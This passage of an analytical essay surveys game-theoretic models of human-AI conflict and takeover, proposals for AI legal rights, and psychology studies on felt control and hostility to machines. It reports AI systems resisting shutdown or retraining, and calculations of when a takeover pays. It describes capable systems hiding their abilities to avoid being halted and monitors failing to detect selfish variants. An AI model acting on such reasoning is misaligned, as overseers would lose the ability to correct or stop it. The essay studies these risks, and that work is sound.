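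Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a power shift: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, which could speed up all further progress. He considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous developments, and cites Fearon's later argument that rational sides may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. In the worked example, humans could accept a fall in their chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.8, but not to 0.2, because after the smaller fall peace could still give them 1.6.

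Some compromises are unstable because they shift power themselves. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker as soon as it does so, and so do people who give one up. An agreement about whether AI systems may improve themselves also shifts power, since even a limited right to do so makes them somewhat stronger. The off-switch, the first means of control many people would think of, may therefore be one of the hardest things to bargain over.

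If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Enemies have often limited wars by observing conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a small game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back if it expects its enemy to do the same, and worse if it expects a total attack. Human enemies can spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. The computers that run the systems may also be in human cities.

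Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He proposes better measurement, war games and more research into how AI systems work internally, so that the two sides disagree less about the odds. He would also cap AI capabilities and rule out systems that improve other AI systems. To keep a war limited, he suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a cluster of computers. Finally, he would have developers use a wide range of designs, so that it is harder for AI systems to combine against people.

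The limits on growth address the commitment problem most directly, because they keep each side's future odds of winning a conflict close to its present odds. Some of the other proposals conflict with one another. A territory would give AI systems a base, which is the kind of power shift Goldstein warns about. If AI systems are too varied to act together, they may also be unable to keep an agreement as a group.

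### Trade as a reason not to attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a reason for war that would exist even if neither side were growing stronger. Under current law, companies own their AI systems. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would do better with a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and so has a reason to shut down or retrain the first one. Like the coffee robot, the system then has a reason to resist. If a capable system resists, governments might join the effort to shut it down.

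Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humanity and an AI system each decide whether to ignore the other or attack it, meaning try to destroy or permanently disempower it. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points if both ignore each other and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other ignores it and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

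Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal penalties would not help much, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to fear from a court. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and because it would benefit the AI system only by making humans correspondingly worse off.

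The private law rights proposed instead would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would not work, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But the two sides could make many small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. A side that destroyed the other would lose the benefits of all future bargains.

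Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side. A side that expects peace then does better by keeping it, since 6 is more than 5, but one that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1 is more than 0. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one half.

Trade thus makes peace possible, but peace still depends on what each side expects the other to do. Evidence that the AI system does not intend to attack would help. A feeling of control would not justify trusting the system's intentions, because it is a belief about what humans could do to the system. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may explain why economically interdependent countries fight less often, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war.

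Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, humans could remain useful trading partners even if AI systems became better at every task. An AI system whose time is extremely valuable in one use may gain by leaving other work to people, even if they do it less well. If AI systems owned property, courts could also take it as a penalty, which helps explain why Salib and Goldstein see basic rights as a prerequisite for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

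Their proposal covers only ordinary private law rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI system have inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would have a lasting reason to respect this settlement because it would also protect them from each other.

That would be hard to combine with an off-switch, because if people may never take away a system's computing resources, it is unclear how they could lawfully switch it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights and shutdown need not conflict, since the law already balances rights against one another and sets procedures for restricting them. It concedes that shutting down a system without rights would take less paperwork, but suggests that a system may cooperate less if people can delete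 it at will. This argument is about what courts could permit, whereas actual control depends on whether the switch would work against a system that resisted.

### When a takeover would pay

Whether an AI system would gain by attacking depends on how patient it is, how likely people are to shut it down, and how much reward it would lose by attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) combines these in one formula. The system earns a reward of 1 in each time step it runs, and in each step people shut it down for good with probability *s*. It values a reward in the next step at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so a patient system has a γ close to 1. The system can also take over, which subtracts *C* from its reward once, and afterward nobody can shut it down.

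If the system cooperates for as long as people let it run, its expected total reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)). If it takes over at once, its expected total is γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 and a takeover is worth 99 minus its cost, so the system gains from a takeover that costs less than about 49 steps of reward. For a less patient system, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the takeover would have to cost less than about 3.7 steps. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the system would not take over even at no cost.

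Fear could set off a spiral because, as Saklakov notes, an AI system expecting an attack would have more reason to fight. He keeps the chance of shutdown fixed in his calculations, but his formula can also be used to work out the effect of raising it. For a system with γ at 0.99, raising the chance of shutdown from 0.1% to 10% per step raises the loss the system would accept to take over from about 8 steps to about 90. People who felt in control might use the shutdown switch less often and so give the system less reason to attack. This is a better argument for step 5 than the worked example, because human calm changes what the AI system stands to gain. But it works only if people do use the switch less, and if they are wrong about the system, they are giving up their protection.

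Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI system and trying to shut it down first, with each side knowing the other's incentives. He concludes that no stable peace is possible if the system would lose nothing by a takeover, because either humans would foresee the danger and act first or the system would. If it would lose something, peace can last, but it isn't guaranteed. People who wrongly suspected a harmless system might still try to shut it down, so Saklakov wants people to be able to see that AI systems are aligned (given goals that agree with human values).

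Saklakov's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure left the system with nothing, the patient system in the first example could expect 49.5 from a takeover with no other losses, slightly less than the 50.25 it could expect from cooperation. Making a takeover unreliable could therefore be enough to keep the peace. Saklakov acknowledges this when he mentions institutional controls that would make confrontation harmful to the attacker or likely to fail. His proof also has a gap when a takeover would leave the system exactly as well off as cooperation. The system then has no reason to prefer attacking, so peace can still be an equilibrium in the usual sense.

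His other remedy is to give the system a very large penalty for harming people or seizing power. The result that such a system never attacks is true more or less by definition. Building one and checking that it has this incentive is difficult. Saklakov cites results suggesting that an exact check could require an impractical amount of computation for a complex system.

### When AI systems no longer need people

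Trade protects humans only while AI systems need something from them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as that need declines. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni's test for it is whether humans are better off than they were before AI, which is stricter than testing for peace.

In his model, humans and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI system is fully productive only if humans get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it depends on. Otherwise it can produce only a fraction θ of its full output, so θ measures its independence. AI also makes humans' resources more productive, so they need a smaller share to live as well as before. If the system doesn't care about humans at all, it will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is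 the fraction of its output that depends on them.

In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need only a tenth as much to be as well off as before. If a tenth is also enough to keep them useful to the AI system, trade can satisfy both sides only until the system can produce 90% of its output alone. This limit doesn't depend directly on how capable the system is. A very capable system that still relied on people to make its chips would leave them some leverage, while a less capable one that could make its own might not.

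People would have a second source of leverage if they could impose losses on the AI system when bargaining failed. Mohseni assumes that as the system became more capable, these losses would shrink relative to what it could produce.

Even a system that still depends on people may not treat them well. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks broke down. For humans, this could be worse than life before AI, because they might have lost land or energy to the system by then. A system with enough bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working, so even in peace they could be worse off than if they had never built it.

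Once the AI system is independent and people can no longer make it worse off, people stay above their old standard only if the system cares about them. Mohseni measures this care on a scale from 0 (it cares only about its own goal) to 1 (it cares only about human welfare). When people need a tenth of the resources and the system's capability is 10, one of his formulas gives a minimum level of care of about 0.61. At a capability of 1,000, the minimum is above 0.99. He warns that such figures depend on the units. The rise towards 1 doesn't depend on the units, but it does require that the system's use for extra resources grow without limit compared with people's. If people's productivity grew as fast as the system's capability, the minimum could level off below 1.

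Mohseni includes a commitment problem much like the one in the worked example, except that humans can halt development of a more independent AI system instead of attacking one. They halt it if they expect the later bargain to be worse than the present one, even when some later division would be better for both sides. A binding promise from the system would avoid losing that better outcome. Humans would have to secure the promise while they could still halt development, because they would have less bargaining power later.

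People might not know when to halt an AI system. If they would halt any system known to be highly capable, a highly capable system does better by hiding its abilities, as long as hiding is easy and detection is unlikely. This holds even for a system that cares about people, if it also values continuing to operate. Tests would then be least informative when people most needed them, and could create the same false belief that kept humans from acting in the worked example.

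Mohseni's model parallels Hendrycks's argument about natural selection among AI systems. In the model, variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Suppose that well-behaved variants leave 10% of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. If overseers detect a selfish variant 15% of the time and take away half its resources, the average penalty is 7.5%, so selfish variants still spread faster. If they detect it 25% of the time, the average penalty is 12.5% and selfish variants die out. If the overseers are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as selfishness spreads.

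Mohseni recommends that people track how much AI systems still depend on them, as well as how capable the systems are. He also recommends that they preserve their ability to impose penalties, set up binding commitments early, and not base decisions to halt a system on its capability alone. He argues that overseers should come from outside the AI population they watch, and that penalties should be large enough that selfishness brings no advantage. He also wants decisions about who controls computing power to take account of who would benefit.

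Salib and Goldstein's proposed rights would help in this model only while continued trade was worth more to the AI system than breaking the rules. Once people had lost their leverage, the law could protect them only if another AI system, or a constraint built into the system itself, enforced it. People would have to trust whichever it was.

An independent AI system might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, although the relationship would no longer benefit both sides. His more pessimistic results depend on AI systems becoming more independent over time and wanting the resources that people use. He gives reasons to expect this but does not claim to have proved it.

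### Who would be fighting whom

Each of these models simplifies by treating humanity, at least at first, as a single player. In practice, whoever launched a preventive attack would suffer most of the harm while everyone else shared the benefit, so each country might wait for another to act. People who own or profit from AI systems might oppose an attack altogether. Humanity's 0.9 chance of winning in the worked example therefore applies only if people act together, which they may never do.

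Mohseni finds a similar problem in peacetime. If an AI system can buy what it needs from several competing groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, could do well while most people did not.

A preventive attack would probably be made by one state on another state's data centres, so it would be a conflict between states over AI rather than a conflict between humans and AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers this danger and finds reasons to doubt that it will happen, since policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency could make preventive war less likely, but it could also lead states to underestimate the danger from AI systems that escape control.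 The same trade-off appears in the worked example.

In a conflict between states, humans make the promises, and they may find this easier than an AI system would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. This looks difficult if the rivals are very confident that the United States would gain such a lead and abuse it. If they are unsure, which is the more realistic case according to the paper, credible but imperfect signs of restraint might be enough to stop them from attacking.

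A far stronger AI system may have no reason to bargain. Goldstein excludes such systems from his model, and Salib and Goldstein also set aside those that would need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. But Goldstein also argues, in discussing power shifts, that AI systems may improve suddenly and quickly. If so, they could pass through the range that the models cover before anyone had negotiated a treaty or tested a new legal right. The models are most useful for the period before AI systems pass that range, when people still have something to offer them or a way to threaten them.

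Present systems pose the opposite problem, because they may not have stable interests to bargain over. A bargain requires a partner that will want roughly the same things next year, and Salib and Goldstein say that today's systems are only beginning to pursue goals over time. In the replacement tests described earlier, changing a single word altered how strongly models resisted. Developers also copy and replace models, so it isn't clear which system would own the property or owe the debt. *Against Coercion* leaves the question of how to tell copied agents apart for further discussion.

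AI systems' unstable interests make a deliberate AI war against humanity less likely for now, but they also make it harder to reach an agreement that would prevent one later. Humans could still launch a preventive attack merely because they believe a stronger opponent is coming.

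## Whether a feeling of control reduces hostility to machines

Fear of being overtaken can lead to an attack only if it first turns into hostility. Psychologists have tested parts of this process by randomly assigning people to different messages or tasks and comparing their responses. Most of these experiments measured how threatened people said they felt, which policies they favoured or whether they would use a tool, and none staged a conflict between people and AI.

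### Realistic and identity threat

The psychologist Walter Stephan and his colleagues developed intergroup threat theory to explain prejudice between ethnic and national groups. According to the theory, people turn against another group when they believe it endangers their own, whether or not it does. Realistic threat is perceived danger to the group's safety, jobs and resources. Identity threat, which Stephan called symbolic threat, is perceived danger to what makes the group distinct and valued. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to take her job perceives a realistic threat. A novelist with a secure income who hates the idea of software writing novels perceives an identity threat.

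Control should work better against realistic threat, because people can use an off switch to stop a dangerous machine. It is less clear how an off switch would help the novelist, since the software writes just as well when she can turn it off. For roughly this reason, Turing expected people to feel humbled even by machines they controlled.

People worry both about machines themselves and about how other people will use them. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of robots in everyday life. Many feared that the robots would threaten human relations and identity, and many also feared that someone would use the robots for evil.

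Losing control is one of several things that worry people about AI at work. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) reports a survey of about 2,050 employees that measured worry about losing control separately from worry about changes to their work, skills and status. Across regions, average scores ranged from 2.2 to 2.3 for loss of control and from 3.1 to 3.4 for changes to work.

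### Machines that outperform people

If being surpassed is threatening in itself, people should feel more threatened when they hear that a machine is better than they are. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 311 American adults recruited online. Each participant watched a four-minute video, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with a robot. Some saw the Geminoid HI-2, an android that has hair, skin and clothes and closely resembles its engineer. Others saw NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. In half the videos, the robot and the narrator said that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these things.

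The participants then rated how far robots in general threatened people and how much they supported robotics research. The average ratings were:

| Robot and message | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
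| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The claim of superiority raised both kinds of threat by about 0.4 standard deviations for the android, but had no significant effect on either for the humanoid. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The combination of appearance and ability explained about 2% of the variation in answers.

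Yogeeswaran and colleagues expected the claim of superiority to matter on its own, but it did not. This fits poorly with step 3 of the argument, which says that people take being overtaken as a loss of position. The researchers suggest that people may find a less humanlike robot less threatening because they assume it is still under human control. That would fit step 5, but the researchers did not ask participants how much control they thought humans had.

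Resemblance to people is the other obvious explanation. In three studies, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) showed participants pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. They found that a humanlike appearance provoked negative reactions partly because it threatened the distinction between people and machines. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot, which has no body but can converse more like a person than either robot in the 2016 videos could.

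People may also feel personally outdone, without thinking about the human species. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes experiments in which participants imagined getting help at work from ChatGPT or a colleague, with or without asking for it. The researchers measured threat with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and warn that unrequested help can backfire. Asking for help leaves the decision with the worker, so this result gives some support to the idea that control matters. But unrequested help also implies that the worker needed it, which may hurt whether or not she can refuse.

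### Groups that expect to lose their majority

The best-known experiments on a group losing its position concern white Americans. The US Census Bureau had projected that racial minorities would together make up most of the population by about 2042. In *On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America* (2014), the psychologists Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson reported four experiments in which some white participants learned of such a shift and others did not. Those who learned of it leaned further towards conservative positions, even on some policies that had little to do with race.

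In one of these experiments, some participants read about the projection and then read that white Americans would probably keep their higher average incomes and wealth. Unlike participants who read only the projection, they did not become more conservative. This suggests that people react more to a loss of rank than to a change in numbers, and that reassurance can remove the reaction.

That is good evidence for the general idea behind step 5, but the reassurance was about rank rather than control, because participants were told that their group would stay on top. The equivalent message about AI would be that it won't supersede humans, which would be false if supersession were under way. Craig and Richeson did not test whether people who expect to lose their rank feel better if they still control something.

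Researchers disagree about how widely the findings apply. Brenda Major and colleagues found in 2018 that the projection increased concern about group status, and support for Donald Trump, only among white Americans who identified strongly with their ethnic group. Among those who identified weakly, it made views of Trump less favourable. The reaction also depends partly on how the news is presented. The projection counts many people of mixed ancestry as minorities. Dowell Myers and Morris Levy found the same year that white readers felt less anger and anxiety when a news story instead used a broader definition of white and described growing diversity with a lasting white majority.

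The comparison with AI is loose. A group can lose its majority without anyone surpassing it in ability. White Americans had also lived with a racial hierarchy, and with politicians who appealed to it, for centuries before they read the projection that they would become a minority. Few people have identified with humanity as a group in the same way, although machines that rivaled humans might lead them to.

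### Machines that can refuse an order

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck came closer to testing the effect of control in *Can we control it?* (2017). They showed American participants a video of robots doing various tasks. One group heard that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other heard that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater threat to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

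The obedient robots also produced less identity threat, the opposite of what Turing's remark would suggest. But people tend to regard making one's own choices as a human quality, so a robot that only follows orders is less like a person. It may threaten human identity less for that reason, rather than because people can command it. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) likewise links people's aversion to autonomous technology to two separate concerns, control over the immediate situation and human uniqueness.

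The experiment also did not test the kind of control that most proposals for keeping people in charge call for. The robots were either obedient or free to disobey. A third group could have heard about robots that make their own decisions but have a working off switch. That group would have shown whether control calms people about autonomous machines, or whether people are calm only about machines that are not autonomous.

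Złotowski and colleagues also report that both kinds of threat mediated the effect on attitudes, and that realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. These results are consistent with autonomy making participants feel threatened, and that threat leading them to oppose the robots. But the experiment varied only autonomy, so it can't establish that the threat came before the opposition. Participants who disliked the robots for some other reason may have rated them as more threatening because of that dislike.

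In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with AI instead of robots and found much smaller effects. In their first experiment, 254 American adults read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In one version Corion could not turn itself on, while in the other it turned itself on when it liked and abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat.

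Participants rated Corion's autonomy at an average of 75 out of 100 in the version that described it as autonomous and 12 in the other. But reading about the autonomous Corion raised the perceived harmfulness of AI in general by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the autonomous version would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the descriptions had no effect.

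Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. Autonomy explained about 1% of the variation in perceived harm in the first and 0.3% in the second. Autonomy did not significantly change support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments.

This last result does not rule out a political effect of fear. In the first experiment, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If each standard deviation of perceived harm added 0.51 standard deviations of support for bans, the 0.28 rise in perceived harm would have increased support by about 0.14. The observed increase was 0.12, too small to detect reliably with 254 people. The later experiments had more participants but a weaker effect on perceived harm. A description of one AI system seems too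 mild a treatment to change anyone's politics measurably.

Reading about the autonomous Corion also made people more inclined to say that AI systems deserve respect and decent treatment. In the first experiment this effect was 0.44 standard deviations, larger than the effect on perceived harm. *Robocalypse?* (2021) also found that people were ambivalent about robots. Participants listed assistance and companionship among the assets of robots, and social isolation and threats to privacy among the risks. An AI system that escapes human command may therefore attract both sympathy and hostility.

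### Control over a government that uses AI

Most people will never give an AI system an order, but they do depend on governments that use AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured how this affects their sense of control. Each of 1,198 people in Britain read three short scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some scenarios described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it with clear benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about one of three problems:

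- the government could no longer manage without the AI;
- people could not properly challenge its decisions;
- nobody could see how it reached them.

Participants then rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.14 when officials did the work and about 4.5 when AI did it and the scenario mentioned only benefits. It rose to between 5.36 and 5.43 when the scenario mentioned one of the problems. The increase from 4.14 to 5.43 is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. The share of people who felt a lack of control rose from 45% to 82% when they read about dependence on AI.

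In the scenarios with only benefits, people felt less in control but trusted the government more, by half a point on the same kind of scale. So a weaker feeling of control did not by itself make people turn against the government. They seem to have accepted losing some control in return for better service, at least when the scenarios mentioned no drawbacks.

When the scenario did mention one of the problems, trust fell below its level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI. Feeling less in control may not be why, because the added paragraphs also gave them other reasons to want less AI. A decision that nobody can explain or challenge is more likely to be unfair, and the paragraph about opaque decisions also raised concerns about data privacy.

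Wuttke and colleagues lowered people's sense of control and did not try to restore it, so they did not test whether reassurance would work. People felt less in control when they learned that a decision to use AI was hard to reverse, challenge or inspect, which suggests that reassurance would have to address those problems. A government could make AI easier to remove and its decisions easier to appeal, which would also increase people's actual control. It could also avoid mentioning the problems, which would have looked nearly as successful in this experiment.

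### Algorithms that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, did give people more control and measured what they then did. People often refuse to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make larger ones. Participants had to predict how well real American high school students had scored on a mathematics test, using facts about each student, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. (A student at the 60th percentile has done better than 60% of the others.)

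The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 participants. Only 32% chose the model when they would have to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by as much as they liked.

The second study tested how much control people needed, using 816 people recruited online. When they could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. A change of 2 percentiles is real control, but it does little to correct a model that is off by 17.5. Participants with that limit adjusted the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

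People who could adjust the model's forecasts did better and earned more because they were more willing to use the model, not because they were good at correcting it. In a third study, with 818 people, those who had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round were at least as accurate as those who could change them, but they were less satisfied.

Before the second round, participants could choose a new method. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to accept them with no power to change them, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having had some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. But the groups also differed in the feedback they received, because people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so did not learn how inaccurate they were.

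This is the best evidence that a small amount of control can change behaviour towards a machine, and it bears on both questions about control. People resisted the model less when they had more control over it. But once they could make minor changes to it, they gave it most of the work, and some then gave it all of the work. That was sensible because the model was harmless and forecast better than they did. If an AI system's goals differed from theirs, the same willingness could lead them to hand over control to it.

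But these people can hardly be called hostile to the model before they could adjust it. It didn't threaten their jobs or standing, and they lost a few dollars at most by ignoring it. The effect also applies to human forecasts. In a follow-up with about 2,000 people, being able to make small adjustments raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people may generally be more willing to commit to outside information if they can modify it.

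### Seeking order elsewhere

People who lack control don't necessarily try to get it back. According to compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues set out in *God and the Government* (2008), people find it distressing to think that events are random. When they feel they have little control, they put more faith in something outside themselves that seems to keep order, such as a strong government or a God who directs events. In one experiment, participants who recalled a recent event they had no control over then expressed stronger belief in a controlling God than those who recalled an event they had controlled.

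Applied to AI, this theory could predict the reverse of step 4. People who felt powerless might welcome an AI system that promised to run things well. Or they might look for somebody to blame. In *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010), Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild argued that a powerful enemy can be less frightening than chance, because people can at least watch and understand an enemy. When they threatened participants' sense of control, the participants believed more strongly in the conspiratorial power of a political opponent. In another study, people were especially likely to believe an enemy influenced their lives when society seemed disordered.

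If this is right, a government that visibly kept order could make even people with no personal influence over AI less tempted to see AI companies as all-powerful enemies. This mechanism would differ from step 5, because these people would feel that somebody else was in control.

The evidence is shaky. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated the experiment on religious belief in the United States and the Netherlands, using a method they had committed to in advance, and did not find the effect. Their result makes it risky to rely on brief exercises, such as recalling an event, to change how much control people feel. It doesn't refute the studies of enemies, which measured other outcomes.

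### Having a say

Researchers have also studied whether people accept decisions more readily when they can speak first. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The students who could speak beforehand rated the procedure fairest. But those who spoke only afterwards, when their opinion could not change the goal, still rated it fairer than those who could not speak did.

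This supports part of Platformer's claim that people who believe they can rein in AI companies will be less likely to turn to violence. People value having a say even when it has no influence, though they value influence more. But Robert Folger, who studied reactions to unfair pay, described a "frustration effect" in which people become more resentful if they speak up repeatedly and nothing changes. A public consultation on AI that the government then ignored might do more harm than no consultation.

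These studies measured ratings of fairness. The evidence about aggression comes from research less closely related to AI. In *When Ostracism Leads to Aggression* (2006), Wayne Warburton, Kipling Williams and David Cairns arranged for other people to exclude some participants and include others. All the participants then heard unpleasant blasts of noise, but only some could decide when each blast began. Each participant then chose how much hot sauce a stranger would have to eat, knowing that the stranger disliked spicy food.

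Excluded participants who had no control over the noise served more than four times as much sauce as any other group, while those who could control it were no more aggressive than people who hadn't been excluded. A little control over something unrelated to the exclusion was enough to prevent the extra aggression, even though the researchers didn't let these participants back into the group or let them punish anyone.

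This result fits step 5 better than anything in the research on machines, and it suggests that control might prevent aggression even after people have lost standing. But the sample was small, and being left out by a few strangers is very different from watching machines take over one's profession. The participants also attacked an uninvolved person, so their anger may have had little to do with who had hurt them.

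### What a direct test would have to measure

A direct test would have to vary two beliefs separately: whether AI is surpassing people, and whether people can control it. That requires four groups. Suppose researchers measured hostility on a scale from 1 to 7 and got these averages:

| | People feel in control | People do not feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not surpassing people | 2.0 | 2.2 |
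| AI is surpassing people | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Here, learning that AI is surpassing people raises hostility by 1.2 points among people who lack a feeling of control but by only 0.1 among those who have one. A feeling of control would be weakening the link between supersession and hostility, as step 5 requires. If the bottom row were instead 3.2 and 3.4, a feeling of control would lower hostility by 0.2 whether or not people learned that AI was surpassing them, and learning it would raise hostility equally in both groups.

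The researchers would also have to measure threat separately from hostility. If people who felt in control reported less threat, the feeling of control would be breaking the chain at step 3. If they felt just as displaced but were less hostile, it would be breaking the chain at step 4, as we would expect from Turing's remark.

To test whether a feeling of control reduces hostility to machines, researchers would have to vary perceived control while keeping actual control the same. Otherwise, a calm participant might just have judged correctly that the machine was safe. For instance, they could give all participants the same AI system with the same working stop button, but explain the button properly to only half of them.

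The experiment should measure behavior as well as attitudes, because many people dislike a technology without harming anyone. It could let participants pay some of their own money to destroy an AI system's work or to reduce a developer's earnings. It should measure these two choices separately, since people might leave the machine alone and punish its makers. The experiment should also last for months, because a message that calms people for ten minutes may no longer calm them after they lose a job, and one that turns out to be false may leave them angrier than before.

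Serious violence is the hardest outcome to study, because few people commit it and researchers cannot ethically provoke it. Even a mild stand-in, such as sabotaging an AI system at a cost to oneself, would require a large experiment. If 1% of participants would do this and a feeling of control halved that share, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. None of the experiments on machines described here had that many participants in total. To study real attacks, researchers would probably have to compare places, such as towns where residents could vote on a planned data centre and similar towns where they could not, and count the threats and acts of vandalism that followed.

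## How people can feel in control without being in control

People may be calm because they can stop an AI system or because they wrongly believe they can, so we can't infer from their calm that they are still in charge. Other people may be able to stop one without knowing it.

### Four combinations of felt and actual control

| | People feel in control | People do not feel in control |
|---|---|---|
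| People have actual control | A hospital regularly practises working without its scheduling AI. Conflict is unlikely, and patients are safe if the system fails. | Residents could vote down a data centre but assume the council has already decided. Some give up, others turn hostile, and a working safeguard goes unused. |
| People lack actual control | Officials sign off an AI system's decisions without being able to check them. Conflict is unlikely at first, but nobody prepares for a failure. | A country cannot switch off the AI that runs its payments without halting trade, and everyone knows it. People may revolt, submit or try to rebuild what they lost. |

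The outcomes in the table are expectations, since no experiment has compared all four cases. Even the hospital's position doesn't guarantee a good result, because people can make bad decisions with a system they control or use it against one another.

The officials who cannot check their system are like the humans in the earlier worked example, whose false confidence prevented an early war but led to greater losses later. Still, a false feeling of control can make life better until people need actual control. In experiments that David Glass and Jerome Singer described in 1972, people who believed they could stop bursts of loud noise by pressing a button persisted longer at puzzles afterwards, though hardly any of them pressed it.

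People who know they have lost control have a reason to try to regain it, so in the long run they may do better than people who haven't noticed. People who know this are also more likely to fight, and they may fight when it is too late to win.

Writers on AI seldom discuss people who have control but don't feel it. Psychologists have studied a similar state, called learned helplessness. In a 1974 experiment by Donald Hiroto, students who had heard loud noise they could not stop often failed to stop a later noise, even though they could have done so by moving a lever.

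In politics, the belief that a matter is settled can make itself true. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 voters oppose a data centre and 40 support it. If half the supporters vote but only a quarter of the opponents do, because the rest think the matter is settled, the opponents lose by 20 votes to 15. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the standard example of a self-fulfilling belief, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

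People who wrongly think that AI has escaped their control might also attack a harmless system or its makers. Reassurance is most justified here because it would be true. Telling the residents that their votes still count could make them less hostile and help them use the control they have.

### The illusion of control

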